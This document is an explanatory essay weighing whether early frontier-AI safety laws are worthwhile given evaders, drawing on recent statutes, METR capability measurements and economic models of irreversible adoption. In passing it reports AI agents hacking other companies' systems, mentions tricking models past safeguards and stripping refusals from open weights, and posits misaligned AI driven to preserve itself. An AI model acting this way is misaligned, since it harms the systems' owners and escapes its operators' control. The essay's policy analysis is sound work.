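# Whether early AI rules are worthwhile if malicious actors ignore them

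## The question and the kinds of actor who might ignore a rule

AI safety rules are laws, contracts and public pledges that aim to stop highly capable AI systems from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer networks, or escaping the control of their operators. Most existing rules apply to a few large companies. One common objection is that it is too early for rules, because the systems are still limited, nobody knows what form the danger will take, and a rule written now will probably miss it. Another is that careful companies will obey the rules while criminals and hostile governments ignore them.

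People often conflate the objection that a rule comes too early with the objection that malicious actors will ignore it. Waiting might solve the first problem but not the second, since a criminal who would ignore a law in 2026 would also ignore it in 2030. And even a rule that bound every developer on earth could come before anyone knew what to test for.

### What "early" means

Whether systems are "limited" depends on which systems a rule is for. In 2023 the argument was about GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio collected objections he kept hearing, including that GPT-4 was "not that impressive" and that nobody could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio agreed that the AI of the day lacked fundamental pieces, but he wanted rules for superhuman systems, which he expected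 within 5 to 20 years. The two sides could therefore agree about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether to legislate.

The systems have changed a great deal since. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models write most of the code at the major AI companies. Anthropic's legislative proposal of the same title reports that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. By December the White House was offering reassurance that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

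Amodei's position shows how what counts as "early" changes. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the risks were unclear, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic, which sells the models in question and so has a commercial stake in how they are regulated, therefore supported laws that only required disclosure. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for compulsory testing, modeled on aviation safety. But he thinks it is still too early to write rules for future systems, which he says may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. A requirement to test models for hacking ability is no longer early, though a licensing scheme for systems that could run a research laboratory without people may still be.

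### How a rule picks out a model

The usual target is the *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is awkward to write into a statute, because nobody can measure it until the model exists. Lawmakers use *training compute* instead: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A standard estimate for language models is

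training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens comes to about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. That is just over the *compute threshold* of 10^26 in the American state laws, the amount above which their duties begin. The developer can do this sum before switching on a single machine, which is much of the attraction. The weakness is that compute measures effort, and two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

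Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse a request, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with the copies people download, and a user with enough hardware can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This transfers part of the stronger model's ability at lower cost, so a developer may obtain a dangerous capability while staying under a regulatory threshold meant to cover it.

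### Five kinds of rule

The term "AI regulation" covers at least five different measures, though people arguing about it tend to treat them as one. An outsider, meaning anyone who breaks a rule or isn't covered by it, affects these measures in different ways.

*Disclosure* rules make a developer publish its safety plans and test results and report accidents, but they set no limit on the model itself. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Disclosure reveals nothing about a developer who doesn't report, but it can show a government what the leading models can do and therefore what others may soon have.

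Amodei's version of *testing before release* would let the government block or reverse a model's release after an independent assessment. The current American arrangement is much weaker. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to show early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A presidential order of 2 June led to a wider review framework, but the framework is voluntary, and in September a coalition was still asking the president to make it public, in a letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

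*Security of model weights* means protecting them from theft. A thief gets the model without paying to train it and without any of the owner's controls. Developers are usually willing to follow this rule, which is meant to stop outsiders. Anthropic's proposal would have developers defend against insiders as well as foreign intelligence services, test those defences regularly, and report "distillation attacks", in which someone extracts a model's abilities through its outputs.

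*Limits on development* forbid or delay the training of certain models. Deliberate delay is called pacing. Outsiders matter most for these limits, because a developer who stops can lose ground to one who continues. None of the Western rules described below imposes such a limit. The closest is New York's filing requirement, which bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

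*Control of inputs* restricts access to what a developer needs, above all the specialised chips used in AI data centres. An export control binds the chip seller, so the buyer's willingness to obey matters less if the buyer has no other supplier and cannot smuggle chips in.

So the objection that bad actors will ignore the rules is a serious one against limits on AI development, but much weaker against rules that require server rooms to be secured.

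### The rules in force or agreed

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must all document their models. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

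In the United States, the binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 was first, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above 10^26 operations (Glassman, *California's SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes its two signings. Illinois's SB 315, the newest, closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that it also requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which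 no other state had required.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord in person on 29 September 2026, but it has no legal force. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the signing followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

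The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

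| Rule | Whom it binds | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | Text of the Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | DLA Piper; Glassman |
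| New York RAISE Act | The same groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same groups; yearly outside audit for large developers | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, by their own promise | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Stan |

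In early December 2026, only the European and Californian rules were in force. Every entry is aimed at companies, mostly ones that already publish some kind of safety plan.

### Four kinds of outsider

Some criminals use a model that someone else developed. An extortionist might pay for a commercial chatbot and ask it to find a way into a hospital's network. Extortion is already a crime, but the New York and Illinois laws place their safety duties on developers and none on users, so they contain no rule for this person to ignore. The criminal can trick the model into helping despite its safeguards, or switch to a model that has none. A rule on developers might therefore stop even someone who ignores every rule, if the better models all have safeguards that hold. State hackers who rent a commercial model are in much the same position, whatever their government builds elsewhere.

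A domestic developer that evades the law is a more familiar problem. Suppose a company splits its training into stages so that no single run passes 10^26 operations, or puts the model in a subsidiary with hardly any revenue. New York's statute addresses both tactics by adding later fine-tuning to the original compute and counting the revenue of affiliated companies. The company might also lie about its test results. "They will ignore it" here means that they will break the law and hope to escape notice, and the usual remedies are inspection, informants and punishment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, protects employees who report violations and gives auditors access to unredacted documents.

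The punishments are light. New York and the Illinois text both cap the main civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, those caps equal 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's sales. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could also train a model above the compute threshold and, without evading the rules, owe only the lighter duties. It would not face the main penalties either, because both texts apply them only to large developers. Anthropic's proposal would narrow this gap by also covering any company that spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, and it would tie fines to worldwide revenue.

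A foreign company beyond the law's reach may be doing nothing illegal where it operates. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models, answers first to China's AI rules. On paper, the RAISE Act still covers a model that operates even partly in New York, and the EU Act covers any company that sells into Europe. A foreign developer that wants those customers has a reason to comply. One that only posts its weights online gives the regulator very little to fine or shut down, and the weights stay available even if the regulator acts. For this group, ignoring a rule mostly means declining to do business on the rule-maker's terms, and a government that objects has to work through market access, chip supply or the developer's own government.

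The last case is a state programme, such as a defence ministry training a model in a classified data centre. The rules in the table deliberately exclude it. In New York and Illinois, only an individual, a business or another nongovernmental body can be a developer, and both states exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The EU Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So a state programme, whether American or Chinese, can go ahead without breaking any of these laws.

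Only an agreement between governments could bind such a programme, but governments can refuse to join or can join and cheat. Bengio considered both possibilities in 2023. He thought secret projects would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists than open ones, and that other governments could help to detect and punish them. This is plausible for a project that has to stay hidden, but much less so for a large state that refuses to sign and builds openly with a national budget.

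## The case for making rules while systems are still limited

Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bengio expected superhuman AI to be 20 to 100 years away and thought safety rules could wait until researchers understood the systems better. He changed his mind because language models had improved much faster than he expected, largely through scale alone, and he could no longer rule out that the remaining gap would close within a few years. He answered the Wright brothers comparison by saying that a technology with over 100 million users is well past that stage.

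His main argument is about timing. A year later Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, set it out like this: nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take many years to put in place, if not decades. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives at date T, lawmakers start work at date W, and they need a period L to finish. The time without protection is

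gap = W + L − T, or zero if that is negative.

If lawmakers start only when the danger appears, people will be unprotected for as long as it takes to make a law, whether the danger comes in 2028 or 2048. The EU took 52 months to get from a proposal to duties that applied to general-purpose models. At that speed, a law begun in 2023 would have been ready eight months before the early end of Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years, and one begun a year later would have been four months late. If the danger arrived at the late end, lawmakers could have waited more than fifteen years to start, but they can't know that in advance.

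Bengio also tries to show that the case doesn't need a confident forecast. In 2023 he asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that no relevant rules appear:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI.
- B: someone would then tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
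- D: existing defences would hold.

He then combined them:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If someone gives A a 30% chance, B and C even odds, and the defences a 90% chance of working, the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.1, or a little over 2%. People insure against smaller chances of much smaller losses. But a sceptic who puts A at 1% and keeps the other estimates gets less than 0.1%, and no data can settle which of them is right. Bengio himself accepts that expert guesses alone are not enough to set policy.

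To cover dangers nobody can yet describe, Bengio proposes duties that suit any dangerous technology: monitoring, capability evaluation, licensing, reporting and auditing. He points out that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and that a global regime covers biological agents without naming every pathogen. The atomic example is weak, because those proposals led to no working controls and physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. The biological example is better, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which Bengio presumably means, bans agents by purpose and so applies to pathogens that nobody had made when governments signed it.

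His list mixes duties that need very different amounts of knowledge. A company can report that its model broke into another firm's network even if no official foresaw it. A licensing office needs a standard of danger to decide which models to refuse. So the argument from generic duties works well for reporting and monitoring but less well for licensing, and it gives almost no help in choosing the capability level at which development should stop. Bengio concedes part of this when he mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. His later essay recommends laws that state principles and leave the regulator room to adapt, as he says American aviation law does, because he expects rigid rules to fail when a technology changes quickly.

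### How far capability moves while a law is made

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. How much AI changes in that time depends on the measure used. The best-known measure is the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

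METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task much faster than a person would.

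If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a lead time of L months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days when it counted only models since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most recent figure, a still shorter 3.6 months, citing The Information's account of METR's November update.

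| Doubling time | Growth over 40 months | Growth over 52 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | about 74-fold | about 270-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | about 630-fold | about 4,300-fold |
| 3.6 months (reported November 2026) | about 2,200-fold | about 22,000-fold |

The bottom row shouldn't be taken as a forecast. By Faisal's account, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A task 2,200 times as long would take some 44 working years, and no one could set or mark it. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If the true doubling time is 10% longer than 3.6 months, growth over 40 months falls from 2,200-fold to about 1,100-fold.

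AI progress while the EU was legislating is more solid evidence. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 61-fold rise in 29 months. GPT-4 appeared almost two years after the Commission published its proposal. The individual estimates are rough (the range for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes), but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the true rise to be small.

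The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The lead-time calculation depends on the doubling time, so it avoids most of this error.

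The rate of improvement may also change while a bill is in committee. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even at the lower figures, a legislature couldn't rely on the doubling time it measured at the start.

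None of this measures danger directly. The tasks are tidy and have checkable answers, and models do worse at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A longer horizon on cybersecurity tasks is reasonable evidence of hacking ability, but much weaker evidence of whether a model could plan a campaign of attacks over several months or help a novice through the practical work of making a pathogen.

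The lead-time argument also counts against writing detailed rules early, though advocates of early rules usually treat it as a reason to hurry. If capability changes 61-fold between draft and enforcement, a test that lawmakers specify in the draft will probably be useless when it takes effect. Lawmakers can safely start early on the slow parts, which are the legal power to demand information, the agency that uses it, and a procedure for updating technical standards without a new statute. Some rules also need far less than 52 months. The White House Accord, which could move quickly because it is not binding, set its first deadlines about three months after the signing. The horizon would not quite double in that time.

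### Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

Rules take time to make, so they might arrive too late. Economists have a separate argument for caution when a harm is irreversible and people will know more later, and it would hold even if legislatures were quick.

In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. If people leave it alone this year, they can still build next year, but if they build now, they can't get the wilderness back. If they also expect to learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone lets them use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this extra benefit *quasi-option value*.

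Suppose a company can publish the weights of a strong model now or in a year. The first year of public use is worth 10 units to society. After that, there is a 70% chance that the model is harmless and brings another 50 units, and a 30% chance that someone finds a catastrophic use for it, at a cost of 100. A year of private testing would show which. The expected values are:

- publish now: 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 15
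- wait, then publish whatever the tests show: 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5
- wait, then publish only if the model is harmless: 0.7 × 50 = 35

An analyst who forgot about the testing would compare 15 with 5 and publish at once. The quasi-option value is 35 minus 5, or 30 units, which is enough to reverse the decision. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from being able to act on the test results, since nobody in the example is especially averse to risk.

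The argument fails in some versions of the same example. If a year of testing would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 5 and the company should publish. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it before any damage occurs, releasing it now is worth 10 + 35 = 45, more than waiting is worth. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to test a model before publishing its weights, and to secure weights against theft, since the owner can't recall a stolen copy either. It doesn't justify delaying a hosted chatbot whose worst failures are embarrassing and fixable.

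The value of waiting also depends on outsiders, because keeping a model unpublished is less useful if someone else publishes an equally capable one. Suppose a developer outside the rules will do so at the end of the year with probability q, regardless of the rules. Waiting is then worth 35 − 30q, which is more than publishing now is worth as long as q is below two-thirds. With these numbers, a rule can be worth having even when evasion is more likely than not, though not when it is close to certain.

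Delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies in the year before an AI-assisted treatment arrives does not benefit from what society learned by waiting. Bengio accepts that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later", and thinks this worthwhile if the alternative is a risk of everyone dying. That is reasonable when the feared harm really is catastrophic. For smaller harms, a regulator would have to weigh the harm caused by delay against the harm it prevents.

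### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning from a single decision to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses (a "disaster" in the model). If it does, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

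Society doesn't know at the start whether a disaster is coming, but it learns as time passes. If μ is the current belief that there will be one, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming at all, then each quiet year lowers μ according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A planner who cares about total output, minus damage, should let a sector switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

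Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, since the old technology's output is gone for good and the damage δ exceeds what the new technology produces. Both losses continue into the future, discounted at the rate ρ.

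The planner therefore introduces the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as years pass without one. More surprisingly, faster improvement can justify *slower* adoption. The damage term contains 1/(ρ − g_N). With a discount rate of 4%, this is about 71 when the technology grows at 2.6% a year and 500 when it grows at 3.8%, so future damage counts seven times as much. A short delay also gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

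In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, even odds of getting stuck, and damage worth one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. With the same numbers, the condition above implies that the first sectors adopt the slower-growing technology after about 18 years and the faster-growing one after about 9, so the latter starts sooner but spreads more slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

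Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the model's inputs are, so the figures of 40 and 60 years should not be read as advice. The 60-year figure is so long largely because the 3.8% growth rate is close to the 4% discount rate, and the model stops working if growth exceeds the discount rate. The result about faster growth also depends on large damages. Where a disaster would cost a sector less than the new technology produces, faster growth calls for more adoption, although a gradual start is still best.

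Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption for policy is that society learns at the same speed however little the technology is used. But if people discover dangers mainly by using a system, keeping it out of every sector also prevents them from learning about those dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. They also note that faster adoption could be best if rules or other measures can prevent misuse, so good safeguards can partly replace delay.

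Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need to know the damage in each one. A uniform tax delays adoption without changing its order. A policy they call a regulatory sandbox lets low-damage sectors use the technology and bars the others from using it until a set date. They prove that at least one such sandbox is better than no rule whenever firms bear less than the full damage.

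This model supports early limits on *use* in places where failure would be severe and hard to reverse, such as power grids or weapons systems. It does not support a halt to training, because it takes technical progress as given and covers only who should adopt the results. It also assumes a single planner whose decisions bind every sector, with no secret laboratories or other countries, so it can't show whether restraint by some is worthwhile when others carry on.

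### Institutions take years to build

Even a government that only wants to be ready to act later has work to do now. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines what each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would need to work. Many of the requirements depend on things that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI speeds up its own development, and there are hardly any qualified auditors.

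Agreeing on definitions can take as long as developing technical methods. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The term "critical safety incident" could cause the same trouble in AI law. Khan's example weakens Bengio's claim that reporting duties are generic, because someone still has to decide what counts. But it strengthens Bengio's claim about lead times, since the four years came after the statute passed.

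Technical testing shows the same problem. By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models had outgrown its tasks. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If models can't yet design useful evaluations, as METR found, governments will have to hire people who can.

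Those people are scarce. Khan writes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He expects the main difficulties to be competing with industry pay and setting up classified computing. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if the center missed its evaluation deadline. If the center were understaffed, the requirement would be close to meaningless, at least for the models it didn't evaluate in time.

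Another reason to begin early is to give regulators a legal right to see evidence. METR assessed Anthropic by agreement, and the company kept the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible worry, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusions. A regulator with a statutory right to unredacted records could check them in confidence.

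Advocates add that an industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows richer. Bengio says technology lobbyists have already deflected or weakened bills in many countries, and he expects the stakes to be enormous. This argument seems plausible but is the least tested part of the case. A larger industry has more money for lobbying, but it also has more accidents and more angry customers, and some of the biggest companies now ask for federal rules. Acting early also risks regulatory capture. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would design its tests with developers, and Khan warns that a neutral law that relies on tests shaped by industry would in effect be an industry regime.

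The institutional argument is strongest for measures that governments can use whatever the danger turns out to be, such as trained evaluators, access to records and protection for whistleblowers. Khan considers disclosure the quickest to set up, because companies already publish safety frameworks and existing laws offer templates. She also suggests that government inspectors might be faster to organise than a new private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. OpenAI's plan would cancel overlapping state laws, and her main warning is that if Congress did this before the federal tests existed, working rules would disappear years before their replacement was ready.

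## The case for waiting, and how early rules have aged

Bengio's opponents can naturally start with the Collingridge dilemma, which he concedes in passing. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, because people don't yet know what harm a new technology will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

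Advocates of early rules stress that a technology gets harder to control with time, and advocates of waiting stress how little is known about its effects early on. Both use Collingridge's dilemma fairly, but it doesn't show which problem is worse for AI. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and advised choosing options that people could easily correct once they learned more. That advice applies to laws too, because a statute can become hard to change once businesses depend on it.

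### What lawmakers don't know

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, defends "permissionless innovation", meaning that inventors shouldn't need approval in advance. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach to policy. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to block certain new federal and state AI rules for a limited time, while officials worked out which problems deserved them. At a minimum, he wanted Congress to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models. American lawmakers had introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

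Thierer's precedents for a moratorium are a 1998 ban on discriminatory internet taxes and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight limits run until 2028. Thierer credits such measures with helping young industries grow, but they also suggest that a moratorium can be as hard to end as a regulation. He names no discovery about AI that would end his proposed moratorium early. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

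The case for waiting depends on mistakes being hard to undo. Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that companies reorganise around a statute, and some then have reasons to keep it even if it works badly. Their best example is California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture, which in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame retardants. People understood the harm to health only later, and California didn't replace the standard until 2013.

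James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, borrows the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" for regulation that comes before anyone understands the problem. In *Rules for Robots*, he wants officials to show, with more than a few anecdotes, that a serious or systemic problem exists. He also wants them to define the result they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. This is sensible for biased hiring software, where researchers can count the mistakes. It works less well for an engineered pandemic, because the first conclusive evidence could be the pandemic itself.

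Broughel also argues that society should by default rely on resilience (markets and the wealth to cope with whatever happens) rather than prevention. He sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, and favors resilience alone in four of them and prevention alone in none. But two of those four involve no danger, and in the other two no policy would work. In every scenario with a real danger and a workable remedy, his verdict is "prevention or resilience", so the count gives little reason to prefer either one in those cases.

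### Existing law and small companies

Existing law still applies to AI while legislators wait to write new rules. Thierer has told Congress that fraud, civil rights, product recall and liability laws already cover it, and he quotes the Massachusetts attorney general saying much the same. Dickinson and Frazier would leave most disputes to the common law, which judges develop case by case. If a chatbot's owner keeps publishing a known falsehood about someone, a court can apply ordinary defamation law. If a self-driving car crashes, a court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have listed in advance.

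This argument is persuasive for harms with a victim who can sue, a cause a court can trace and a defendant who can pay. A catastrophe might meet none of these conditions, and compensation can't make up for mass deaths. Dickinson and Frazier allow for "targeted, temporary statutes" where AI creates new systemic risks, which are the risks that frontier laws address. Liability can also slow innovation. Gans, an economist discussed below, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

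Another objection is that compliance favours large firms, which can afford lawyers. Thierer quotes "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony from September 2025. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws are meant to protect smaller developers from this disadvantage. But Frazier notes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Their objection is plausible if larger customers demand the same paperwork from suppliers, though Frazier gives no figures.

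Frazier distinguishes "Powerful AI" from "Boring AI." As an example of regulation without evidence, he cites proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to software. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them. He makes a good case for leaving ordinary products alone until there is evidence, but he would still allow government to act on proven risks at the frontier. The disagreement is then about how much proof government needs before it acts.

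### Learning about harm by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman argued for gradual adoption on the assumption that society learns about a technology's dangers just as fast when nobody uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) works out what a planner should do if people discover harms mainly through use.

His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to use AI, from x = 0 (nobody) to x = 1 (everyone). Full use brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner starts with a probability μ that it is harmful. If it is, use reveals this with probability x, so full use settles the question and no use teaches nothing. After a first period without bad news, the probability falls to

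μ′ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

Suppose the planner can withdraw the technology. Full use is then worth b − μd in the first period. In the second it is worth δ(1 − μ)b, where δ is the weight on later benefits, because the planner keeps the technology only if it proved harmless. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The conference draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from its payoffs.) If b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9, the planner should go ahead when the chance of harm is below 49%. With no prospect of learning, the limit would be 33%.

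The answer changes if nobody can reverse adoption, and again if a laboratory can find the harm without public use, which Gans calls "lab learning". This table applies his assumptions to the same numbers and shows the best level of use in the first period. The last column assumes that laboratory tests have an even chance of finding a real harm.

| Initial chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
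|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 35%, a planner who would otherwise reject the technology should try it on a moderate scale even though the step is irreversible, because the information is worth the risk. At 30%, a planner who would otherwise adopt it fully should hold back. If laboratory tests are available, waiting for the results is best in all three cases.

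Gans's argument fits some harms much better than others. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests can't show what happens to schools when every pupil has a chatbot. But a developer can test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights, which is irreversible. The last column applies in that case, and Gans's model also supports testing first. In a 2024 article for a general audience, Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause.

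### Europe's rules, from proposal to partial delay

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use. Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, for example, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same system can write a poem or rank job applicants. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal. The Council and the Parliament then changed the draft, and their changes included a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

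The 2021 draft of Europe's AI Act did not address what became the most important AI product within two years, and sceptics could fairly say they would have predicted this. The omission did less damage than it might have because lawmakers corrected it before the Act passed. Had Europe enacted the 2021 text quickly, it would have had to amend the law almost at once.

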